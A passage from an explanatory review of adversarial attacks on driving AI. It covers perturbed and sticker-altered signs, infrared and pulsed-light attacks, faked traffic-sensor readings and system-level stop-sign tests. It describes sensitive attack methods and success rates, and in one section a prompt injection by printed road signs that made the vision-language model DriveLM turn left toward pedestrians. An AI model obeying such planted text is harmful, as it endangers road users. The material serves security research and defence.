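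On small photographs from CIFAR-10, the researchers' attack had an average score of 52, compared with 92 for an older method that changes a few pixels strongly. This is weak evidence, since they chose which pixels to change in order to keep that score low. Their test of durability is more useful. When they added heavy random noise to the finished pictures, 62 per cent of their attacks still worked, compared with 21.5 per cent at equal scores for the method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which changes every pixel faintly. The faintest changes may therefore be the first to disappear when a real camera takes the picture.

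Another measure, correlation, compares the pixel values of two pictures as a whole and equals 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. In their work on German signs, Khalid and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.95 with the original picture. This threshold can allow noise that most people would notice on a plain red sign. If the noise is unrelated to the picture and its standard deviation is *r* times the picture's, the correlation is 1/√(1 + *r*²). In a picture whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, noise with a standard deviation of 0.08, or about 20 of 255 brightness levels, gives a correlation of 0.952 and passes.

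Structural similarity is more sensitive to noise in areas of flat colour. It compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images within small windows and averages the scores. In a window of flat colour, noise creates a pattern where there was none, so that window's score falls sharply.

The direct test of imperceptibility is to show people the original and the altered picture in random order and ask which is which. If they are right only about half the time, they cannot see the change. Luo and colleagues offer example pictures, and Khalid and colleagues write that their images pass "subjective" tests, but neither group describes a panel of viewers, so their claims of imperceptibility rest on formulas and the researchers' own visual judgment.

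### TrISec

TrISec, the 2018 method that made a classifier misclassify a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit, is a white-box attack, but the attacker has not seen the network's training images. Khalid and colleagues used it on VGGNet, an image classifier they had trained on GTSRB.

The method compares the network's output with the wrong answer the attacker wants, and works backwards through the layers to find how each pixel should change. Once the network gives the wrong answer, the method multiplies the noise by one minus the correlation, so a correlation of 0.9, for example, leaves a tenth of the noise. If the weaker noise no longer fools the network, the search resumes. The method then does the same with structural similarity, which must reach 0.99.

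The first successful version of the altered stop sign had obvious noise, with a correlation of 0.901 and a structural similarity of 0.813. In the final version, these values rose to about 1 and 0.999, and the network gave the wrong answer with almost 95 per cent confidence.

For comparison, Khalid and colleagues scaled down the noise from the method of Goodfellow and colleagues. The noise still fooled the network at a hundredth of its full strength but not at a thousandth. They concluded that older attacks cannot pass both similarity checks and still fool the network. However, noise at a strength between these two might have done so.

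The results are example pictures, with no success rate for the roughly 12,600 test pictures in GTSRB. They show that this network can confidently misclassify a picture nearly identical to the original, but not how often this happens.

### The customary test networks are easy targets

A well-known sticker experiment from 2018 used two networks, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, named after the datasets they were built for. Researchers kept testing new attacks on them for years. Pavlitska and colleagues wanted to know how far the published results depended on using the same two networks.

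The researchers trained eight network designs on both datasets. Three were commonly used in this research: the two from 2018 and CNN-STN, which includes a component that can straighten and centre the sign. The other five were generic image classifiers (ResNet18, EfficientNet, DenseNet, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2). All eight performed similarly on unaltered images, with accuracies of at least 99.2 per cent on US signs and between 96.1 and 99.4 per cent on German ones.

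The white-box attack came in two versions. The inconspicuous version favoured white, grey and black marks that could pass for dirt or graffiti. The visible version had fewer restrictions and often produced bright colours. Pavlitska and colleagues tried both versions on a stop sign and a speed limit sign.

LISA-CNN was the easiest to fool and had the highest confidence in its wrong classifications. Under the inconspicuous attack, the other two customary networks classified a US stop sign as a 45 mph limit with 80 and 89 per cent confidence. ResNet18, DenseNet and EfficientNet made the same error with only 31 to 47 per cent confidence. Neither version of the attack worked on MobileNetV2 or ShuffleNetV2. Pavlitska and colleagues report that, particularly with German signs, attacks that worked on the customary networks could not be reproduced on generic ones.

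They also printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and filmed them while moving the camera closer. This test covered only the standard networks. The table gives the targeted success rates.

| Network | Training data | Inconspicuous attack | Visible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | German signs | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | US signs | 52.0% | 61.0% |
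| GTSRB-CNN | German signs | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | US signs | 0% | 0% |
| CNN-STN | German signs | 0% | 100% |

Training LISA-CNN on German instead of US signs cut the success rate of the inconspicuous attack from 100 per cent to under 2 per cent. Pavlitska and colleagues think the small size of the US dataset explains the difference. Whatever the cause, two papers testing equally good attacks on networks trained on different datasets could report success rates of 100 and 2 per cent.

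The zeros for CNN-STN on US signs arose because the almost invisible changes did not survive printing and filming. In the computer, the network had classified both altered stop signs as speed limit signs with at least 89 per cent confidence.

Earlier success rates against LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN are still correct for those networks, but they are a poor guide to how well an attack would work on the sign reader in a car. Success rates measured on different networks also don't show which of two attacks is stronger. TrISec's result is not directly affected, since it concerns VGGNet, a type of network that Pavlitska and colleagues left out because of its size.

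The paper's own comparison covers only two signs from each dataset and one attack method, with the same settings for every network. An attacker who adapted the method to MobileNetV2 might well succeed.

Later work tests a wider range of networks. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports an attack that places patches along the edge of a sign, tested on ResNet18, ResNet50, MobileNet and GTSRB-CNN. Examples built on one network fooled others up to 74 per cent of the time, but those built on the three generic networks seldom fooled GTSRB-CNN. A network that is easy to attack directly can therefore be hard to fool with examples built on other networks. The 74 per cent figure also overstates how well the attack transfers, because the test used only examples that had already fooled the network they were built on. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems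 in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests two commercial systems as well as public networks, though with only two types of sign.

### Attacks on traffic forecasts

In these experiments, a forecasting network typically takes the last hour of readings from sensors in the road, taken every five minutes, and predicts the next hour. Most current designs are graph neural networks, which treat each sensor as a point on a map and let neighbouring points influence one another, since jams spread along roads. An altered reading from one sensor can therefore spoil the forecast for another road whose own sensors are working properly. In sensor data, a change counts as imperceptible if someone monitoring the readings would take it for sensor noise.

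Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, altered the readings of 10 per cent of the 325 sensors in a dataset from the San Francisco Bay Area. Because an attacker cannot know future traffic, Liu and colleagues used the network's own forecast in place of the true values and searched for readings that would push the output away from it. The average error across all sensors rose from 2.0 to 6.1 mph. When they developed the attack on a different network and transferred it, the error still reached 4.6 mph. In Los Angeles, where the forecasts were already less accurate, the best attack raised the error only from 6.4 to 7.9 mph.

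These changes are described as imperceptible, which is hard to accept because the limit was 0.5 on a speed scale from 0 to 1. If that scale represents 0 to 80 mph, a sensor could be wrong by 40 mph.

The attacks in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) were much closer to real sensor noise, with changes of 2 per cent of the average value in the data. The paper also compares each attack with random noise of the same size. On hourly traffic volumes from Istanbul, random noise raised the error of a forecaster built on the language model GPT-4 by 11 per cent, while the attack raised it by 56 per cent. The attack raised the error of the other four forecasters built on language models by between 8 and 31 per cent, but that of two conventional networks and TimeGPT, a large model trained only on time series, by only 4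 per cent or less.

Differences between models are even larger when the attacker knows the weights and can make bigger changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, tested general-purpose forecasting models on readings from Seattle's road sensors, among other data. TimesFM's error grew by 27 times its normal size, while UniTS's grew by a third. Across their datasets, the most recent readings influenced the forecast most, so a check for tampering should probably start with those.

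By 2023, adversarial training seemed to offer a defence. In *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*, Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023) trained a forecaster on both attacked and ordinary readings. With a fifth of the Bay Area sensors under attack, its error was about 2.0 mph, compared with 6.4 mph for the same network trained only on ordinary readings. Accuracy on ordinary readings hardly changed.

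Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, argues that such results are reassuring only because the tests were unrealistic. Few attackers could reach a fifth of a region's sensors or would want to make the whole map slightly wrong. Someone who wants to divert traffic needs to affect only one stretch of road. An average over all sensors hides this kind of attack. If the error at 5 of 325 sensors rises by 30 mph, the average error rises by less than 0.5 mph.

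Zhang also replaced the limit on the size of each change with a requirement that the false readings resemble a real slowdown, developing smoothly over time and agreeing with nearby sensors. In one Bay Area example, traffic on a stretch with five sensors was moving at 68 mph. False readings of about 59 mph at those sensors and their immediate neighbours made the network forecast a jam at 31 mph. A five-mile trip that takes 4.4 minutes would appear to take 9.7, enough to send drivers another way. An operator would notice the lower speeds but take them for ordinary congestion, so by the definitions used for road signs this attack is inconspicuous rather than imperceptible.

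On the Bay Area data, the 2023 defence reduced the average error on the targeted stretch only from 41.1 mph to 39.7 mph. Training on the new attack itself reduced the error to 14.3 mph, and adding a detector for readings inconsistent with their neighbours reduced it to 11.9 mph, still about six times the error on clean data. A forecaster that ignores false slowdowns may also ignore real ones, although Zhang's detector raised no alarms on the slowest quarter of genuine readings.

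Other studies, such as *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025), examine attacks on the data from which a traffic model learns. An attacker who alters this data makes the model faulty before it goes into service, and needs no access to live readings.

### If an attacker can edit pixels

Critics of digital attacks object that someone able to edit a camera's pixels already controls the car. To change pixel values, an attacker has to get between the camera and the network. Someone who has taken over the driving computer can do this, but could also send false steering or braking commands, which is simpler and doesn't depend on fooling a network. The objection is sound for that kind of attacker. Khalid and colleagues themselves list access to the input data as an assumption that attack designers still need to relax. Digital success rates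 are therefore of little use for estimating the danger from a stranger at the roadside.

It is weaker where access to the data gives an attacker no other control. A roadside camera may send its pictures over a network to a control centre, and an attacker on that connection could alter them without being able to operate the signals or anyone's brakes. A car also has many components, and breaking into one does not always give access to the rest; some experiments on cruise control assume an attacker who can alter its inputs while the car is moving.

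Traffic data offers the clearest examples of manipulation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues mention man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone changes data on its way from sender to receiver. Zhang points to research on electromagnetic interference, which can make a sensor in the road register a nonexistent vehicle or miss a real one. Some attacks require only the attacker's own equipment. In 2020, for example, the artist Simon Weckert used 99 smartphones to create a false traffic jam on Google Maps.

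Digital attacks are also useful as a measurement, even if nobody could carry them out on the road. A tester who controls every pixel can rule out poor printing or bad light as the reason an attack failed, try thousands of pictures, and repeat exactly the same test after each retraining. Liu, Liu and Jiang similarly argue that white-box tests of forecasters help explain how attacks work and supply examples for training.

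Like a robustness certificate, the result covers only the changes that the test allows. The search must also be good enough to find the worst of them. In the Seattle tests, a white-box attack, which has full knowledge of the model, raised TimeMoE's error by 25 per cent, while an attack that could only query the model raised it by 39 per cent. An attacker with full knowledge can do at least as much damage as one without it, so the white-box attack must have missed more damaging changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model's internal switching between sub-networks disrupted the search. Pavlitska and colleagues measured the resistance of MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 with a single white-box method, which may also have missed more damaging changes.

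## Experiments with real signs, roads and light

A physical attack has to reach the network through the air, a lens, a sensor and the camera's image-processing software. Faint digital perturbations are often lost in these steps, as Pavlitska and colleagues found when they printed stop signs that had fooled CNN-STN on the computer. Researchers have therefore looked for changes that a camera records clearly but people overlook.

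### What a change to a real sign must survive

Distance causes much of the trouble. In a camera image that is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, a stop sign 76 cm across is about 42 pixels wide at 30 metres and 126 at 10 metres. A 2 cm mark on the sign is about one pixel wide at 30 metres and three at 10 metres. The network therefore receives a different pattern at each distance, and at 30 metres the mark may blend into its surroundings.

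The viewing angle changes whenever the car turns or changes lane. Clouds, street lamps and dirt on the lens alter brightness and colour, and the camera alters them again when it adjusts its exposure. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov et al., 2017) describes further limits on the attacker. Printers reproduce some colours wrongly. Many digital attacks change the whole picture, but an attacker at the roadside can alter only the sign, not its surroundings. The change also can't be too faint for the camera's sensor to register.

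The usual answer is to design one perturbation for many views at once. A digital attack searches for a change *d* that causes a large error in one picture. The physical version simulates many views of the same sign, some nearer, some tilted, some darker, and searches for the *d* with the largest average error:

$$\max_d \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(T_i(x+d))\big) .$$

Here *T*ᵢ produces the *i*-th simulated view, *N* is the number of views, and *L* is a score that rises as the network's output moves away from the correct answer. If *L* runs from 0 to 1, a change that scores 1 in one view out of a hundred and 0 in the rest averages 0.01. A change that scores 0.6 in eighty of the views averages at least 0.48, so the search selects it over the first. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation.

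Changes that work in many views are usually larger and easier to see. The method also prepares an attack only for the conditions its designer simulated. Eykholt and colleagues mixed simulated views with photographs of real signs, because simulation can miss physical effects. Testers face the same problem, since a sign reader that passes in every simulated view may still fail in one that was left out.

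### The argument of 2017

By 2017 researchers had shown that a printed adversarial picture could fool a classifier through a phone camera. In July of that year, Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth argued in *No need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection in autonomous vehicles* that this was no threat to cars. They reasoned that a moving car records a sign from many distances and angles, so a perturbation that works in a few frames will fail in most others. They tested detectors on altered road signs and concluded that the detectors of the time could not be fooled this way.

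Athalye and colleagues designed pictures, and then 3D-printed objects, to fool a classifier on average across many views, so the attacks kept working as the viewpoint changed. Eykholt and colleagues applied the idea to full-sized road signs.

The researchers attacked two classifiers they had built, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, with full white-box access. One attack covered a stop sign with a faintly altered poster of a stop sign. The others used black and white stickers that could pass for graffiti or street art. The researchers first photographed each sign from 15 fixed positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They then filmed some of the signs from a car approaching from about 76 metres away at up to 32 km/h, and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the network classified a sign as the wrong speed limit the researchers had chosen.

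| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint poster | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Art stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti stickers failed in five of the 15 positions, four of them at 1.5 metres and one at 3 metres. They worked every time from 4.6 metres outwards, and a car has to read a sign well before it gets that close. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames. A wrong label in 85 per cent of frames would easily win such a vote. Jia and colleagues, by contrast, calculated that an attacker must succeed in 98 per cent of frames to make a tracked object vanish.

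These results show that a changing viewpoint does not by itself protect a classifier. They only partly answer Lu and colleagues, who had tested detectors, whereas Eykholt and colleagues cut the sign out of each frame by hand. When Eykholt's group cropped less exactly, the art stickers produced the intended label 70 per cent of the time on LISA-CNN and any wrong label 90 per cent of the time. On GTSRB-CNN the figures were 60 and 100 per cent. In December 2017 Eykholt's group published a note on an improved version that worked against the detector YOLO.

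There are other reasons not to apply the figures to cars in general. The moving tests consisted of a few recordings on one straight track, and Pavlitska and colleagues later found both classifiers unusually easy to fool. Eykholt and colleagues also did not ask observers whether the stickers looked like ordinary vandalism.

### Changes that look ordinary

Drivers look at the number or arrow in the middle of a sign and pay little attention to the rim. The attack in *The Outline of Deception*, published in December 2025, therefore changes only a thin band along the edge, using colours and textures close to those of the sign. Its best success rates, around 90 per cent, come from digital tests. For the physical test, the researchers printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone in daylight, from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and at angles of up to 15 degrees to the side. They had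 designed the bands with full access to the network GTSRB-CNN, which misclassified 78.3 per cent of the photographs. Three other networks misclassified 43 to 52 per cent of them.

If a printed sign filled the width of the page, photographing it from 1.5 metres was equivalent to photographing a full-sized sign from about 5 metres. At 50 km/h, a car covers that distance in less than half a second. The attack's success fell with distance even within this short range, so the test is weak evidence of how it would perform at 20 or 30 metres, where a car needs to read a sign.

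It is also unclear how noticeable the bands are. The researchers judged this with similarity formulas and left a study with human viewers for later. On the scale they cite, people clearly notice a colour difference above a certain threshold, and their design let the band's average colour differ from the sign's by slightly more than that.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, from November 2025, describes an appearing attack, which makes a detector report a sign where people see something like a logo or a piece of street art. The attack does not alter real signs. The researchers produced the designs with an image generator, a network that creates pictures from a written description, and guided it towards pictures that the detector YOLOv5 classified as a stop sign or a 5 km/h speed limit sign.

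The researchers printed the designs as posters and filmed them outdoors from several angles and up to 30 metres away. Across all conditions, YOLOv5 detected the intended sign in 83.3 per cent of frames. The speed limit design worked in at least 96 per cent of frames in sun, under cloud and at night. The stop sign design worked in 85 per cent of frames in sun, 75 per cent under cloud and 48 per cent at night.

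The researchers had full access to YOLOv5 but not to every system they fooled. In sunlight and from straight ahead, the stop sign design worked on six other detectors in 64 to 100 per cent of frames. The rate was lowest for YOLOv4, which reported a sign in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17 per cent of frames beyond 25 metres. Designs made by this method also fooled the sign readers in two production cars.

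This group tested human observers, which few others have done. They showed pictures to 121 people and asked whether each contained a real sign; 90 per cent said yes for a genuine sign and 21 per cent for the new designs. Only 41 per cent thought the new designs were likely to appear in daily life. Most people would therefore not obey such a poster, but most also found it odd. A driver going past has less time to notice this than someone answering questions about a picture, and the study did not measure that difference.

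The answers also show that people look for the word "STOP". When designs made with an older generator method included the word, 68 per cent of viewers saw a real stop sign, compared with 26 per cent when it was missing.

In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) tested a third idea, road paintings that look like ordinary markings from most places but take on the shape of a vehicle when a camera reaches a particular spot. They call this a physical attack and report success rates above 90 per cent in good conditions. But they ran all their tests in simulators, so the figures are not evidence of how well the attack would work with paint on real asphalt.

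The edge bands and posters show that networks and drivers use different parts of a sign. Drivers read the word or number, but the networks changed their answer because of the rim, or reported a stop sign where nothing was written. Tests on ordinary signs cannot reveal this weakness, because the rim, shape, colour and lettering all indicate the same answer. To find it, designers need test pictures in which these features conflict.

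### Light outside human vision

The human eye barely responds to infrared light, which has wavelengths above about 780 nanometres, but camera sensors pick up some of it. Most cameras have a filter that blocks infrared because infrared spoils the colours. Some cars use cameras without this filter, since the extra light helps at night. Manufacturers seldom publish such details, so nobody outside the industry can say how common these cameras are. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) write that the Tesla Model 3 has them, to the best of their knowledge. Without the infrared filter, infrared light passes through the colour filters over the pixels and usually shows up as purple, magenta or orange.

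Sato and colleagues shone an infrared laser onto part of a sign, so that the camera recorded a coloured patch on it. Because a sign doesn't move, it is easier to aim at than the camera in a moving car, which was the target of some earlier infrared attacks. The researchers tested stop signs and speed limit signs with four cameras without infrared filters and two common kinds of sign reader. One kind uses a single network to find and name the sign, and the other uses a separate network for each task.

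The attack succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time indoors with everything stationary, and at least 80.5 per cent of the time outdoors with the car moving at up to 13 km/h. Any wrong label counted as a success. The tests did not cover 50 km/h, at which a car would record only about a quarter as many frames over the same stretch of road as at 13 km/h. In this threat model, the attacker does not have the network's weights but knows which recognition model the car uses and can get confidence scores from a similar one.

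In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) replaced the laser with a lamp that projects a pattern over the whole sign. This let them choose which wrong result the network produced, such as a higher speed limit. They designed ten patterns for each of five goals and tested them with an unfiltered camera. The table gives the success rates.

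| Goal | Indoors, stationary | Outdoors, stationary | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Sign read as any other sign | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

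The stationary figures are percentages of ten patterns, so 100 per cent means ten out of ten. A method that worked 75 per cent of the time would still succeed on all ten patterns in about one test out of 18. The moving figures are percentages of video frames, recorded as the car approached from 30 metres away. Zimmer and colleagues kept to 30 km/h or less for safety reasons.

Daylight is a more serious limit. The stationary tests were done at about 1,000 lux (lux measures how much light falls on a surface). The group that filmed the generated posters measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day and 18,000 in sunshine. Zimmer and colleagues simulated levels up to 5,000 lux. The share of German stop signs that they could cause to be misread as a speed limit fell from 69 per cent at 2,000 lux to 15 per cent at 4,000 and 1 per cent at 5,000. Hiding a sign from a detector was easier, and at 5,000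 lux it still worked 85 per cent of the time on one detector and 56 per cent on another.

With a lamp like the one tested, an attacker could realistically choose which wrong answer the network gives at dusk, at night or in a car park, but not in ordinary daylight. Headlights made no significant difference at distances of 4 to 9 metres, partly because regulations limit how much light they may cast at the height of a road sign. Sato and colleagues report that their laser worked both by day and at night.

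Zimmer and colleagues also assumed that the attacker can feed pictures to the classifier and read its scores, perhaps through a debugging interface. In their simulations, getting the classifier to read a German stop sign as a speed limit took several hundred queries on average. A transfer attack, which is developed on one classifier and used on another, does not need this access. In simulated near-darkness, it caused a misclassification of any kind 56 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of classifiers.

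Neither attack works if the camera has an effective infrared filter, because the light never reaches the sensor. Zimmer and colleagues also assumed a car that relies on cameras alone. A stored map could contradict a false speed limit, but they expect a car would probably brake if the camera detected a limit of 20 km/h and the map listed 80.

The wavelength of the infrared light used in these attacks is a strong reason to believe that people cannot see the pattern on the sign. The lamp itself may be easier to spot, since some infrared lamps glow faintly red when viewed directly.

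*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes an infrared display that an attacker can reprogram and trigger at a chosen moment, so an inspector who arrives later may find no pattern.

The weakness comes from the designer's choice of camera. Without a filter, the camera picks up light that drivers cannot see, and this changes the colours that the network receives. Engineers who leave out the filter to improve night vision have to weigh that benefit against this risk.

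### Light that changes too quickly

Many camera sensors record a picture row by row. A lamp that flickers fast enough brightens some rows and leaves others dark, while the eye sees steady light. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible Perturbations*, used this effect to add stripes to camera images without visibly changing the lighting. They made an image classifier, which was general-purpose rather than built for road signs, give an answer of their choice up to 84 per cent of the time.

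Cameras with high dynamic range (HDR) have a different timing problem. To show detail in both bright and dark areas, many of them merge several exposures taken in quick succession, using short exposures for the bright areas and long ones for the dark areas. This works only if the lighting stays much the same throughout. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, pulsed a light at the camera so that some exposures received much more of it than others.

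The extra light can make the final picture darker. Camera makers keep their merging software secret, and the reason may differ between cameras. One plausible explanation is that the pulse overexposes the long exposure, so the software discards it. The software then has to take the dark parts of the scene from the short exposure, which recorded little there.

Domeke and colleagues tried this on eight cameras. Half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and a third of those from a Wyze security camera came out extremely dark, while some other cameras produced brighter pictures or glare. In all ten trials with the Wyze camera, the pulses triggered its built-in response to low visibility. Steady light never did so in ten trials, and neither did flashes at random frequencies. This is good evidence that the timing of the pulses caused the failure, not simply dazzling light.

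Domeke and colleagues also tested a comma 3X, a device that runs the open-source driver-assistance software OpenPilot. In 23 per cent of frames, the area around a traffic cone darkened severely, and the cone's contrast with the background fell by up to 91 per cent. OpenPilot's display also stopped showing the planned path, which they do not attribute to any particular part of the software. The device was outdoors but stationary, so the result does not show how a moving car would behave.

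The attacker needs a clear line of sight and enough light, but no access to the camera, its merging software or the network. In simulation, the attack worked best in dim surroundings, at short range and with the light pointing almost straight at the camera. A passing car would probably meet all these conditions only briefly.

The attack can also work when the light is visible. A driver who noticed a flashing lamp would have no reason to suspect that the car's camera image had gone dark, because cars generally do not show that image to the driver. Whether the attack counts as imperceptible depends on how the pulses look to people on the road, which would have to be tested with observers.

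The camera is vulnerable because it merges exposures without checking that the light was steady. Retraining the network cannot restore details that the merged picture has lost. Ordinary LED lamps also flicker, and imaging researchers already knew that this could spoil HDR pictures. Checking that the exposures agree would therefore help with flicker from harmless lamps as well as with attacks.

### Words and stripes in plain view

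Visible attacks can also work. Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which take in images and text and can answer in words. Because these models can read, writing in the scene may influence them as if it were an instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) exploited this with signs carrying misleading commands. They used software to search for effective wording and then to adjust the signs' appearance.

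According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, the attack succeeded in 81.8 per cent of tests with DriveLM, a vision-language driving model. In one scene, DriveLM normally braked because people were crossing the road. When a sign in the picture instructed it to turn left, it selected a left turn, although the people were still there. In physical tests with printed signs and a robot vehicle, the success rate was above 87 per cent. The tests covered different lighting and viewing angles, but a robot vehicle differs greatly from a car in traffic.

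Plain text was often not enough for the attack to work, and the sign's colours and contrast made a large difference. The attack also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. Anyone nearby can see such a sign, though they may not understand it.

The infrared and sticker attacks make a network misread a sign, but here the model read the sign correctly. Burbano and colleagues found that it could still recognise pedestrians and vehicles while following the false command, so a test that checked only whether the system had found the pedestrians would have missed the failure. The model does not separate authoritative instructions, such as those on road signs, from other words in view, as human drivers do without thinking when they pass an advertisement that says "Turn left for burgers".

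Stripes can disturb the measurement of distance. A stereo camera consists of two cameras side by side, and an object appears at slightly different places in their two pictures. The nearer the object, the larger this shift. If *F* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the gap between the cameras and *s* the shift in pixels, then

$$\text{distance} = \frac{F \times B}{s} .$$

If two cameras are 0.3 metres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object that shifts by 20 pixels between their pictures is 15 metres away. The system finds the shift by looking for the same piece of the scene in both pictures. If the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a shift of 15 or 25 pixels fits the stripes just as well as 20, so the system may put the object at 20 or 12 metres.

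Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's announcement *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). An automated vehicle's perception system then judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks. The announcement gives no success rates or numbers of trials, so it doesn't show how often the error occurs.

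People can see the pattern, and a fence with regular bars can have the same effect without an attacker. The weakness is in the matching step, which has to choose one distance even when several fit. Neural networks that estimate depth from two pictures can have the same problem. For conventional algorithms, Rampazzi's team wrote a software change that recognises repeated patterns and keeps the system from settling on a wrong match. They chose not to rely on training with more pictures of stripes.

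## Simulator and test-track experiments on whole driving systems

Most experiments with altered signs and light counted the frames in which a network gave a wrong output. Whether the car then does something wrong also depends on the tracker, the other sensors and the driver. Timing matters too, because the planner doesn't need a sign until the car has to brake for it. Researchers find out what the car does by running the whole system in a simulator or driving a real car on a quiet road.

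### How late a car can detect a stop sign

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 48 km/h (30 mph), or 13.4 metres per second, and the sign stands at the stop line. If the car brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, it needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{13.4^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 15 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. The tracker needs about 6 frames to accept a new object, and at 30 frames a second the car covers another 2.7 metres in that time. The detector therefore has to start recognising the sign about 18 metres before the line.

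If the detector normally recognises the sign at 25 metres, an attack that hides it between 25 and 18 metres only makes the car brake later and harder. An attack that still hides the sign at 15 metres makes the car cross the line, even if the detector recognises it perfectly at 10 metres.

These figures leave out delays in the computer and the brakes. A delay of 0.2 seconds would add 2.7 metres to the stopping distance. Gentler braking matters more, because at a deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared the car needs 26 metres to stop. A car that always braked this gently and recognised signs only from 25 metres away would overrun even an unaltered sign.

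A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake can do little, because at 15 metres from the line only 1.1 seconds remain. Some production cars keep a detected sign in memory, so a brief early detection may be enough for them.

### Stop-sign attacks in a full driving system

In the conference poster *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested two published stop-sign attacks on a complete driving system. One was the set of stickers that Eykholt's group had designed against YOLO. Neither attack made the car break a traffic rule at the usual speeds for roads with stop signs.

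The group's full study, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), covered three attacks and four detectors. The researchers printed the altered signs at full size and filmed them from the driving lane, from 45 to 4 metres away. They measured how often each detector recognised the sign in each stretch of about 5 metres. In a simulator, they then deleted the sign from the detector's output as often as the detector had missed it in the filmed tests, while a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo software and a speed controller from OpenPilot drove the car. They ran each attack ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h). None of the attacks caused a violation.

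One attack on the detector YOLOv3, for example, hid the sign in 62 per cent of frames between 25 and 20 metres, but in only 10 per cent between 20 and 15 metres. At 30 mph, a camera records about 11 frames in the second range, more than enough for the tracker to register the sign.

The success rates measured on the detectors alone also overstated the effect of the attacks. The stickers scored 71 per cent against YOLOv2, averaged over nine distance ranges, but an unaltered stop sign would score 66 per cent by the same calculation. Five of the nine ranges lie beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 did not recognise an unaltered sign either.

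Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks around the whole system. Earlier designers had given equal weight to a wide range of sign sizes. The new versions, called SysAdv, target the stretch of road between the point where the detector first recognises the sign and the point where the car must start to brake. The table shows how often the car ran the stop sign, with ten simulated runs for each figure. With the original attacks, the car never ran the sign in any of the six cases.

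| Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 100% | – | – |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The researchers excluded combinations in which the car ran even an unaltered stop sign. The attack works better at higher speeds because a faster car must recognise the sign from further away, where it looks smaller and is easier to hide. At 35 mph the car needs about 20 metres to stop, and at distances of 20 metres or more the attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in at least 93 per cent of frames. At 25 mph the car can wait until it is about 10 metres from the sign before braking. Between 15 and 10 metres the attack hid the sign in only 4 per cent of frames, and the researchers had to modify it further to get one violation in ten runs.

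The original attacks failed partly because the car braked hard. When the researchers made it brake more gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared from 35 mph, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20 per cent of runs with one tracker setting and 50 per cent with another. The failure also did not extend to pedestrians. An older attack, a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from the detector, led to collisions in 47 per cent of simulated runs in its original form and 82 per cent after the redesign.

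All these attacks were white-box. The simulator deleted detections independently in each frame, but real misses probably span several consecutive frames, because a reflection or an awkward angle lasts that long. Consecutive misses are more likely to defeat the tracker, so the simulation may understate the danger.

### False lane lines

Automated lane centring gives an attacker a better opportunity, because the car steers continuously by the lane it detects. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) tested OpenPilot's lane centring with an inconspicuous patch that looks like a dirty road repair. The patch makes the network detect lane lines that bend to one side.

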